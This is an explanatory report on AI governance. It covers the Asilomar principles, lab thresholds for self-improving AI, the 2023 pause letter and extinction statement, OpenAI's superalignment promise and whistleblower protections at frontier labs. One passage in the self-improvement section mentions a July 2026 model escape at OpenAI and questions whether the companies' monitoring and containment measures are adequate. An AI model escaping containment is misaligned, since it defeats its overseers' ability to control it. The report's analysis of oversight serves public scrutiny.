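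That was the kind of cooperation the signers had asked for, but it didn't extend to business. Weeks before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests.

Openness about how the models work has declined. In 2017 Shahar Avin, a researcher at CSER, praised the industry labs' commitment to publishing their research. He told Conn that this was becoming a norm and pushing more secretive companies to open up. In 2023 OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that gave no details of the model's size, training data or the computing power used. The company cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Sutskever told The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in its early years.

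Google DeepMind followed with a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic, according to the Financial Times' *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* (2025). In March 2025, Google also released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, several weeks before publishing a safety report on it.

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, produced by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores AI developers out of 100 for openness about their data, computing power, risks and other matters. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the researchers changed some of the criteria and the list of companies in between, so the size of the drop isn't reliable. IBM, two of whose researchers had signed the principles, scored 95. This is probably less because of the signatures than because IBM sells mainly to businesses that want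 to know what they are buying.

The signers might have accepted one defence of secrecy. A lab that publishes its best methods helps every rival catch up, which speeds up the race. A lab that took race avoidance seriously could therefore publish less about capabilities and more about safety. Sutskever defended secrecy partly on safety grounds, but he also mentioned competition, and either motive could lead a lab to the same policy. The delayed Gemini report is easier to judge, since withholding safety information does nothing to slow a race.

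### Systems that improve themselves

Most of the Asilomar Principles use the word "should". Only three use "must", and one of those covers recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The signers agreed that systems designed for this "must be subject to strict safety and control measures", but they did not call for a ban on building them.

This was a distant prospect in 2017 but has since become company policy. In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI says its agents now do about three days of work for every day its human researchers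 work. She also cites a co-founder of Anthropic who thinks AI could be improving itself without people as soon as 2027.

Google DeepMind has a smaller but well-documented example. In 2025 it described AlphaEvolve, a system that uses its Gemini models to write and refine code. AlphaEvolve sped up one operation in Gemini's own training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. The AI slightly improved the process that produces its successors, but engineers set the problem.

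Whether the principle already applies is debatable. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, so it could claim that it hasn't built a system "designed to recursively self-improve". The three-to-one figure doesn't settle the matter, because it measures how long the agents work, not how much they achieve. Over half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). But OpenAI has set a date for an automated researcher, so it can't treat the principle as irrelevant for long.

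The safeguards exist on paper. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI made self-improvement one of three kinds of danger that it tracks, alongside cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It set two levels:

- A model reaches "High" when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. OpenAI must then protect the model more strictly against theft.
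- A model reaches "Critical" when it can do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or when it makes progress that would have taken five months in 2024 possible in about one, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI must then stop further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough.

Google DeepMind also sets thresholds for models that speed up or automate AI research, with stronger security at each. Anthropic's 2024 policy had similar thresholds, the first for a model that could do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, had none and covered only cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons. But that July, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had begun to see its systems improving themselves.

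The rule to halt development is less strict than it sounds, because OpenAI's clause about careless rivals also covers self-improvement. If another lab automated its research first without adequate safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements just when the halt was supposed to apply. It would also have a stronger motive than usual to do so. Rodriguez points out that a month's pause today gives competitors about a month's lead, whereas a competitor with thousands of automated researchers could make several months' worth of progress in that time.

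The measures also depend on the companies' ability to monitor and contain their models, which the July 2026 escape at OpenAI and Anthropic's training error have both put in doubt. Each company sets its own thresholds, tests its own models and can change the rules afterwards. The Asilomar Principles do not define "strict", but it would be an odd word for controls that a company can rewrite for itself.

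### California's endorsement

In 2018, both houses of California's legislature passed a resolution supporting the principles as guiding values for AI development and public policy. More than 60 members of the Assembly co-authored it, and nobody in either house voted against it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023). In 2023, the committee considered a nearly identical resolution. *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists that resolution as enacted.

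Neither resolution requires anybody to do anything. None of the 23 principles mentions profit, though the committee's analysts wrote that they put people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits. No organisation registered as a supporter or opponent of the second resolution, so the AI companies evidently didn't see it as a threat.

The labs behaved differently when California tried to make safety duties enforceable. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and would have let the state sue them over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic cautiously supported it after securing changes, and Musk supported it too. The governor vetoed it. A company can have honest objections to a particular bill, but the contrast shows how little the resolutions required.

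### Whose principles are they?

Legislators endorsed a text that the public had no part in writing, and some critics see this as its main flaw. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) compares the AI conference with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where about 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, discussed genetic engineering. Scientists had voluntarily stopped some experiments the year before, and the meeting set out conditions for restarting them. It became a model for scientists who want to regulate themselves, but its critics say it let experts choose which questions counted and left everyone else to react.

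Blue and Hogan think the 2017 meeting was worse than the 1975 one. The biologists of 1975 were mostly publicly funded and discussed laboratory hazards they understood. Many of the people at the AI meeting had money at stake. Blue and Hogan think they dwelt on speculative dangers from future AI and neglected harms that existing systems were already causing, such as discrimination and surveillance. They quote Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, as warning in 2008 that it would be too late for such an approach once corporate scientists dominated a field.

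Some of their details are wrong. They put attendance at over 1,000 and list Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the industry, among those absent, but Tegmark names her as an attendee, along with the head of the American Civil Liberties Union and a campaigner against autonomous weapons. The principles cover privacy and the use of AI in courts, so the complaint that they ignore present harms is also overstated.

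The central criticism still holds, because the organisers chose the guests, and the public could sign the finished list but not change it. The conditions biologists set at Asilomar in 1975 became federal guidelines for research funding within about a year, so a laboratory that ignored them could lose its money, whereas the AI principles carry no penalty. Within weeks of their publication, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, called the two principles on explaining AI's decisions "much too narrow" in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017). Those two cover harm and court cases, and he wanted developers to disclose what their advanced systems are for and how they work. Without such disclosure, outsiders have to take the companies' word that they are following the other principles.

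The organisers hoped the principles would provide "aspirational goals", according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), and never claimed to be making law. The best argument for starting that way came from Greene, who told Conn he wanted to establish shared norms and expectations "before anyone has a strong incentive to do otherwise". In 2017 few companies were making much money from advanced AI, and people who would later compete fiercely could still meet and agree. Avin added that skilled researchers were scarce enough to hold their employers to good norms.

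Greene's argument also implies that the norms should be tested by whether they hold once there are incentives to break them. So far, the companies have kept the principles' language but added exceptions for competition. In February 2025 Google dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons. Hassabis, who had signed the principle against an arms race in autonomous weapons, defended the change in a joint blog post that cited global competition for AI leadership.

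Lin gave Gizmodo an example of a norm that works without legal force. The United States never joined the Ottawa Treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, he said, but it followed the ban because breaking it would bring worldwide condemnation. In November 2024 the United States agreed to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which had all joined the treaty, decided to leave it, citing the threat from Russia, which had never signed.

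## Why did the lab chiefs who signed the 2023 extinction statement stay off the pause letter?

Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei stayed off the pause letter in March 2023 but signed the extinction statement in May. If they had signed the letter, they would have had to stop training their best models or explain why they hadn't, whereas the statement didn't require them to do anything. That difference is enough to explain their choices, but Altman and Hassabis also argued against a pause on its merits, and some people with no lab to protect agreed with them.

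### Two texts, two months apart

The Future of Life Institute dated its letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its staff wrote the text in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). The institute wanted all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. The labs would spend the time writing shared safety rules with independent experts. If the labs didn't agree quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". Other AI research and the use of existing products could continue.

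The Future of Life Institute also quoted OpenAI to argue for a pause. A month earlier, the company had written that "at some point" it might be important for the most advanced projects to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The institute replied in the letter, "We agree. That point is now."

The Center for AI Safety published its 22-word statement on 30 May. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the signers didn't say how severe the risk was, how to reduce it or who should do so.

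| | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety |
| Request | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority |
| Signatures | Over 1,100 when the press first reported it, later 31,810 | Over 350 on the first day |
| Company signers | Elon Musk, the heads of Stability AI and Conjecture, a few Google and DeepMind staff | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with many of their senior colleagues |
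| Notable absentees | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Geoffrey Hinton, Bill Gates | Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Meta's leaders |

The extinction statement's signers were more senior, but far more people signed the pause letter. Among the letter's first 1,125 names, The Decoder found three researchers from DeepMind, one developer from Google and nobody from OpenAI. Some names on the letter were false, because it leaked on social media before its planned release and people maliciously added others to the list. The Center for AI Safety reported in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that it had confirmed the extinction statement's signers by email or personal contact.

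The two lists don't represent rival camps, since Bengio, Russell and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, signed both. Others preferred something in between. Document Journal's *Geoffrey Hinton has left Google* (2023) reports that 19 current and former leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, including Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, published their own warning about the risks in April. Horvitz then also signed the extinction statement.

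### What the lab chiefs said against a pause

At an MIT event on 13 April, Altman said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023). He denied an early version's claim that OpenAI was training GPT-5. He also complained that the letter did not address the safety problems of what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4. The company had just announced plugins, which let the model act on a user's behalf.

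Altman had a point about precision. There was no agreed measure of how powerful a model was. The institute suggested using the computing power that went into training, but OpenAI hadn't published that figure for GPT-4, so only OpenAI knew exactly where the proposed limit lay. He was also right about plugins, because a model can become more dangerous without further training if developers connect it to email, bank accounts and other software. Still, these were reasons to rewrite the request, and Altman didn't offer a better-specified pause. He called instead for government licences and an international agency, which would have left OpenAI free to continue until governments acted.

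Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, was more direct about competition. When an interviewer asked why he couldn't simply email his engineers and tell them to pause, he replied, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" He saw no effective way to pause without governments (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*).

Pichai was describing the risk of pausing alone, but the letter called on all the labs to pause together. The institute believed that the labs would like a pause and that a joint public commitment would relieve the pressure to race. Any lab chief could have tested this by offering to pause if the others did so under outside inspection, and he would have lost nothing if they had refused. None of the three who signed in May made that offer in public.

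Hassabis has since given a fuller argument, that a pause by the signers alone would be useless because the whole world, including China, would have to stop, and nobody could monitor it. He also thought a long pause could make matters worse. During a ten-year moratorium, chips would keep improving, and by the end a talented programmer at home might have as much computing power as a data centre. The world would then depend on countless unknown developers instead of a few leading labs whose heads know each other.

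That is a serious argument against a ten-year pause on training that leaves chip-making alone, but it is much weaker against a six-month pause, because chips improve little in that time. The institute likewise defended the pause by saying that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. But it also conceded that putting its proposals for government oversight in place would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". So the pause was too short to do much harm, but it probably wouldn't have achieved what the institute wanted either.

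Hinton, who left Google in May so that he could speak freely, provides the best evidence that the objections weren't just commercial. He told Reuters that the risk was existential and close, but still called a pause "utterly unrealistic", according to Fortune (2023). He said China wouldn't stop if the United States did. MIT Sloan reported that he also thought nobody could stop Google and Microsoft from competing in a capitalist system. He wanted development to continue, with comparable resources spent on making it safe.

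Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, refused to sign the pause letter because he thought six months was far too short. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, said that asking one group to pause wouldn't solve the problem, but later signed the extinction statement.

The pause letter would have restricted the company heads who signed it less than those who didn't. Kahn (2023) named Mostaque and Connor Leahy, who ran a small lab called Conjecture. Neither man's company was close to training a successor to GPT-4, so the limit would have held back their larger competitors while barely affecting their own work. These are only two people, and both may have been sincere, but company heads were more willing to sign when a pause would affect them less.

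### Why people signed the pause letter

For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), asked early signers about their reasons. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signers whose addresses they could find and to nearly every early signer at MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people, and respondents who had no time for an interview could fill in an online form. The participants came from five continents and included computer scientists, law professors and company heads.

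Almost none of these signers of the pause letter had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority didn't share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One signer admitted they hadn't read the whole letter.

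The pause letter's signers mostly wanted to draw attention to risks other than extinction, including false information, voice-cloning scams, emotional attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. Several hoped to push regulators into acting. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said that a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but regulators would. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. James Koppel, a software researcher and one of the few who did fear extinction, argued that nobody should build powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

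The study was coursework and wasn't peer reviewed. About three-quarters of the people the students emailed didn't contribute, and very few of those who did were lab employees. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, when it was already obvious that no lab was going to pause, so some signers may have remembered themselves as more realistic than they had been in March.

O'Callahan, who worked for Google, did sign the letter. In *Why I Signed The "Pause" Letter* (2023), he wrote that he agreed with it and thought its proposals very likely to do good, but he too wasn't confident that a pause would happen.

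Many people signed the pause letter because they wanted AI companies to slow down, or wanted somebody to make them, even though they partly disagreed with the text. The 31,810 signatures are therefore not a count of the people who wanted a pause, let alone of those who feared extinction.

### Why the extinction statement drew the lab chiefs

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, kept the statement short on purpose. He told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, reported that Hendrycks also said people might object to small details in a longer text.

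Every added demand gives a potential signer another reason to refuse, but the interviews show that this doesn't affect everyone equally. A specific request mainly puts off the people who would have to carry it out, and for the pause letter those were the people whose signatures mattered most. Vardi could sign a letter he mostly disagreed with because nobody was going to ask him to stop training a large language model, while Altman couldn't sign because reporters would have asked him the next morning when OpenAI was going to stop.

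Meyer made the similar but harsher argument that the lack of detail was a big draw for Altman and Amodei, because the statement made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do next. Others dismissed the statement as marketing.

Yet a signature on a single sentence is in one way better evidence of what the signer believes than a signature on a long letter. Someone who signs 22 words has probably read them and has only one claim to accept. The claim is loose, since people can call a risk a global priority whether they put its probability at 1% or 50%. But it is incompatible with the view that the danger is imaginary, which some well-known people held in 2023.

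Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had scoffed at the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Hassabis has said that he thought long and hard before signing the extinction statement and would have liked an extra sentence about the benefits of AI. He signed because he wanted credible people to contradict the claim that there was no risk at all. He thinks it worked, because anyone who later cited LeCun to dismiss the subject would hear that Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis and Amodei disagreed.

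Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. The Center for AI Safety first showed it to a few prominent researchers, including Hinton. It then circulated inside several labs, where employees signed it.

The extinction statement was less of a revelation for the lab chiefs. Altman had already told a Senate hearing on 16 May that if the technology went wrong, it could "go quite wrong". The new part was that the heads of three competing labs signed the same sentence, which was easier than agreeing on rules. That same month, Altman objected to the European Union's draft AI law and threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over it, before partly backing down.

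### Training went on

No leading lab announced a pause. Google said on 10 May 2023 that it was already training Gemini, its next large model. When it launched Gemini in December, it claimed that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most of the standard tests it used. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023 and the more capable Claude 3 in March 2024.

Altman told the Senate that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 within the next six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). If he was telling the truth, OpenAI didn't train GPT-5 during the six-month pause that the letter proposed, which would have ended in late September. But he had already said in April that the company wasn't training it and wouldn't "for some time", and had criticised the letter's drafters for assuming otherwise. OpenAI happened to be between large models. It promised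 the other labs nothing and let nobody check what it was training, so it gave its competitors no reason to slow down. It announced in May 2024 that it had begun training its next frontier model, and released GPT-5 in August 2025.

Musk, the letter's most famous signer, registered a new lab, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023, nearly two weeks before the date on the letter. When he presented the company to the public in July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could but didn't think it realistic. xAI's first model, Grok, came out in November and was weaker than GPT-4 by the company's own tests. Musk therefore didn't break the letter's rule, which applied only to systems stronger than GPT-4, but he did add another competitor to what the letter called a "dangerous race". Two of his xAI co-founders, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, are on the Center for AI Safety's list of people who signed the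 extinction statement.

The letter had more success as publicity. The Future of Life Institute said within days that UNESCO had used it to urge governments to move faster on the agency's ethical principles for AI, which member states had already adopted in 2021. In April a group of members of the European Parliament rejected some of the letter's more alarming claims but shared the signatories' concern about the speed of development. They asked the American president and the head of the European Commission to call a world summit on AI.

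### What officials did with the extinction statement

Politicians were already working on AI policy when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement. American and European officials were meeting in Sweden on trade and technology at the time, according to DW, and the G7 was due to hold its first meeting on technical standards for AI that week, according to TIME. The center's press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future. A policy change that summer could therefore have had any of several causes.

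But officials did use the extinction statement. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared it online, writing that his government was "looking very carefully at this". Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read it out in her annual speech to the European Parliament on 13 September. Sunak quoted it in full on 26 October, days before he hosted the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, then told his audience not to lose sleep over the risk. Its brevity helped here too, because a politician can fit one sentence into a speech.

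Quoting the statement does not show that the British government acted because of it. Britain had already announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models in April. On 24 May, six days before the statement, Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street, and their joint account of the meeting mentioned "existential threats". The government announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after the statement. The statement may have influenced the timing of that announcement, but eight days is very little time to conceive of an international summit in response to it.

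At Bletchley in November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they left out the word "extinction". Several companies also agreed to let governments test their new models before release. The extinction statement probably made it easier for Sunak to put catastrophic risk at the centre of the summit, but there is no good evidence that the summit depended on it.

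### The companies' promises in July

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have insiders and outsiders test new models before release, to share information about risks, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. They also promised to guard against theft of their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs in order to run. The dangers they agreed to test for included a model's ability to copy itself, which is about as close as the commitments came to the subject of the extinction statement.

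The July commitments that concerned particular models applied only to those more powerful than models already on the market, such as GPT-4. The pause letter had set almost the same limit in March, but it asked the companies to stop there, while in July they promised to run more tests and continue. The letter also called for outside checks and watermarks on AI-generated content, so the commitments match it more closely than they match the extinction statement, which proposed no specific measures. But regulators and researchers had already proposed the same measures, so the match is weak evidence that the letter influenced the companies.

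The White House had begun collecting promises from AI companies before the statement came out. On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the administration announced that several AI companies would let the public test their models at a hackers' conference in August. Meta also made the same commitments as the other companies even though its leaders hadn't signed the statement, which counts against the idea that the statement led to the commitments.

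More companies joined later, bringing the total to 16. The commitments carried no penalties, and the companies kept them unevenly. In 2025, academic researchers scored the 16 companies on their public record and gave them about half marks on average, with OpenAI highest. Most got no marks for the security of their model weights, although a company may protect its weights well without describing how.

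Five days after the White House announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and sharing good practice. They were carrying out one of their July commitments, which was to set up or join such a forum, and they were the same four companies whose heads had met Harris on 4 May. The link to the extinction statement seems weaker. Executives from all four had signed it, and Meta, whose leaders hadn't, joined the forum only in 2024, but Inflection wasn't among the founders even though its head, Mustafa Suleyman, had signed too.

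### OpenAI's 20 per cent

OpenAI made the most specific promise of that summer. On 5 July it announced a team for "superalignment", the problem of how people can control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, who had signed the extinction statement, would lead it with Jan Leike, the head of OpenAI's alignment research. The company said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to this work over the next four years.

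The plan behind the promise was older than the statement. In August 2022 OpenAI had published its approach to alignment research, which already included the team's central idea of training AI systems to do that research. On 22 May 2023, Altman, Sutskever and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had also written about how the world should govern superintelligence. The promise still resembles a response to the statement, because it came five weeks later, from a company whose chief executive and chief scientist had both signed, and the announcement mentioned human extinction. The statement may have made it easier for Sutskever and Leike to win a public commitment from their colleagues, but nobody involved has given it as the reason.

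This promise signalled commitment only if OpenAI kept it, which meant giving up scarce computing power that it also needed to serve ChatGPT's customers and train new models. The wording gave the company leeway, because 20% of what it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, would become a smaller share of its total as it bought more chips. OpenAI didn't say how much computing power the 20% amounted to or how fast the team would receive it.

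Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to "shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power.

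In August 2024 Altman wrote that OpenAI was still committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety, "across the entire company". He presented this as the promise OpenAI had made the year before, but that 20% was for controlling systems that didn't exist yet. Under the new wording, OpenAI could count the ordinary testing it has to do anyway before it releases a product.

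## What did the 2024 right-to-warn letter change?

OpenAI made its biggest concession to former staff less than two weeks before the right-to-warn letter came out, so the letter can't have caused it. OpenAI and Anthropic later published rules on how staff can raise safety concerns. The signers' boldest request was that companies not retaliate against employees who reveal confidential information about a danger after every other route has failed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta don't appear to have promised this. The signers also complained that whistleblower law ignored dangers that weren't yet illegal. Legislators have been more receptive to this complaint, although Congress hasn't passed the bill that would do most to address it.

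### OpenAI's exit agreements

Other safety researchers had left OpenAI before Sutskever and Leike did in mid-May 2024, and most said little about why.

On 17 May the news site Vox reported one possible reason, in a passage that Willison (2024) quotes. OpenAI's exit papers included a non-disparagement agreement, in which departing employees promised never to criticise the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. For many it was probably worth millions of dollars.

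The secrecy clause meant outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they had no complaints or because they had signed away the right to make them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that spring, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). VentureBeat reported that he had joined hoping the company would invest more in safety research as its systems improved, and resigned after losing confidence that it would act responsibly.

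Sam Altman replied to the Vox report the next day. In posts quoted by Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the clause. He called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. He may not have read them closely before signing, though they were important enough that he should have.

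OpenAI then told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their equity and released them from the agreements, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. A commenter on *OpenAI Fallout*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noticed that the company hadn't said it was contacting everyone, and anyone it had left out would still have been unable to complain. That August, Altman wrote that OpenAI had voided the terms for current and former employees.

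### What the signers wanted

The letter came out on 4 June 2024. Eleven of its 13 signers were current or former OpenAI employees. Five former employees signed by name: Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Two more former employees and all four current ones stayed anonymous. The other signers were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who worked there and had previously worked at Anthropic. Nanda was the only person to sign by name while still working at a frontier lab. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

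The signers argued in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account while governments can't. They called on the companies to commit to four things:

- Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
- To set up a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
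- To support open criticism and let staff raise concerns in public, provided they protect trade secrets.
- Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The letter's request about confidential information was limited. The signers accepted that staff should avoid revealing more than necessary and should first use an adequate anonymous channel once their company had one. Until then, the signers wanted staff to be free to go public. This gave companies a reason to build a good channel, since they would otherwise have to tolerate leaks.

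A company could still reasonably object that the signers didn't say who would decide whether a channel was adequate or had failed. An employee whose warning the board considers and rejects may believe the process has failed, and could then publish details that help a rival or a hacker. The signers would reply that a board with money at stake shouldn't have the last word on a danger to the public. An independent organisation might have settled such disputes, but the letter didn't name one or give one the power to decide anything.

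The letter also didn't describe any particular danger that a company had covered up. This is understandable, since the signers may still have owed OpenAI confidentiality, but it meant readers had to trust them that there was something to warn about.

### What the companies did

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It already had an anonymous hotline and had recently formed a Safety and Security Committee, though The Decoder noted that Altman sat on it. Google declined to comment to the *New York Times*. Hilton gave OpenAI credit for dropping the non-disparagement terms but said staff might still fear being fired or sued, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

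In Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), Casey Newton wrote that tech companies tend to answer such letters by breaking up the team that complained and declaring its work everyone's responsibility. OpenAI had just broken up Sutskever and Leike's team.

More than two years later, the four labs' public commitments look like this:

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
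|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bans on criticism over risk, no threats to equity | Dropped one-sided bans in May 2024 and said it won't cancel vested equity | Promised in 2024 that its contracts won't stop staff raising safety concerns publicly | Nothing public | Nothing public on AI risk; enforced a ban on criticism against a former executive in 2025 |
| Anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent body | Anonymous line, with possible referral to a board committee; staff may go to regulators; no independent body | Published policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | No published policy | No published policy |
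| Freedom to raise concerns in public | Protects internal debate and reports to authorities | Only the promise about contracts | Nothing public | Nothing public |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information as a last resort | Treats media leaks as misconduct, unless the law protects them | Nothing public | Nothing public | Nothing public |

A January 2026 review by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that advises AI company insiders, found no published whistleblowing policies at Google DeepMind or Meta (AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026)). A company may still have an unpublished policy, as at least two labs said they did in a 2025 survey (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025)). Google and Meta have public codes of conduct that forbid retaliation against staff who report misconduct. But training a dangerous model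 isn't necessarily misconduct, so these codes may not help a researcher who is worried about one.

Meta's entry refers to Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive who published a critical memoir in March 2025. Meta persuaded an arbitrator to order her to stop promoting it under a non-disparagement clause in her severance agreement. Her book was mostly about the company's politics and management, but the case shows that at least one frontier lab will enforce such a clause against damaging criticism.

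### How much OpenAI's policy protects

OpenAI has published the most detailed rules. In January 2026 it replaced its first public version, a three-page policy from October 2024, with a 13-page one that treats AI safety as a separate kind of concern and gives examples such as failing to follow the Preparedness Framework. AIWI judged that the new policy at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, and called it the most comprehensive of any frontier lab.

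Some of the improvements are weaker for safety concerns than for ordinary misconduct. AIWI praised OpenAI's new deadlines, under which staff should get an acknowledgement within two working days and an update within 30. But the policy lists those steps under misconduct (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI promises someone who escalates a safety concern only a message when the review has finished.

The review determines whether the right people at OpenAI are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. It is not a formal investigation. It would help an engineer whose manager had withheld a test result more than one who thought the company's leaders had seen the result and launched recklessly anyway, because in the second case informed leaders had made the decision. OpenAI can refer a case to the board's safety committee, but the employee has no stated right to appeal.

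OpenAI defines retaliation broadly, including subtle acts such as isolating somebody, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". The difference can be hard to prove. In January 2026, the month the new policy came out, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and colleagues who think she was punished may keep quiet despite the policy.

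AIWI warns that an internal policy doesn't usually give employees rights they can enforce in court, since most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason. It also cites research finding that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. Most employees probably tell their employer first, so that figure doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier than going to a regulator.

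### Which warnings the law protects

In July 2024, whistleblowers complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. They said the company's contracts could penalise staff for taking concerns to federal regulators and made them give up rewards that the law offers whistleblowers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. It is illegal to obstruct people who want to report to the SEC, so the complaint didn't depend on whether OpenAI's models were dangerous. OpenAI answered that its policy protected such disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. As far as is publicly known, the SEC hasn't penalised OpenAI.

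The SEC's rules cover possible breaches of securities law, such as lying to investors. They don't cover the risk that a model could help someone make a weapon, unless the company has misled investors about it. A 2018 Supreme Court ruling also limits the main federal protection for financial whistleblowers to people who have reported to the SEC, so staff who told only their employer would not qualify.

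| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
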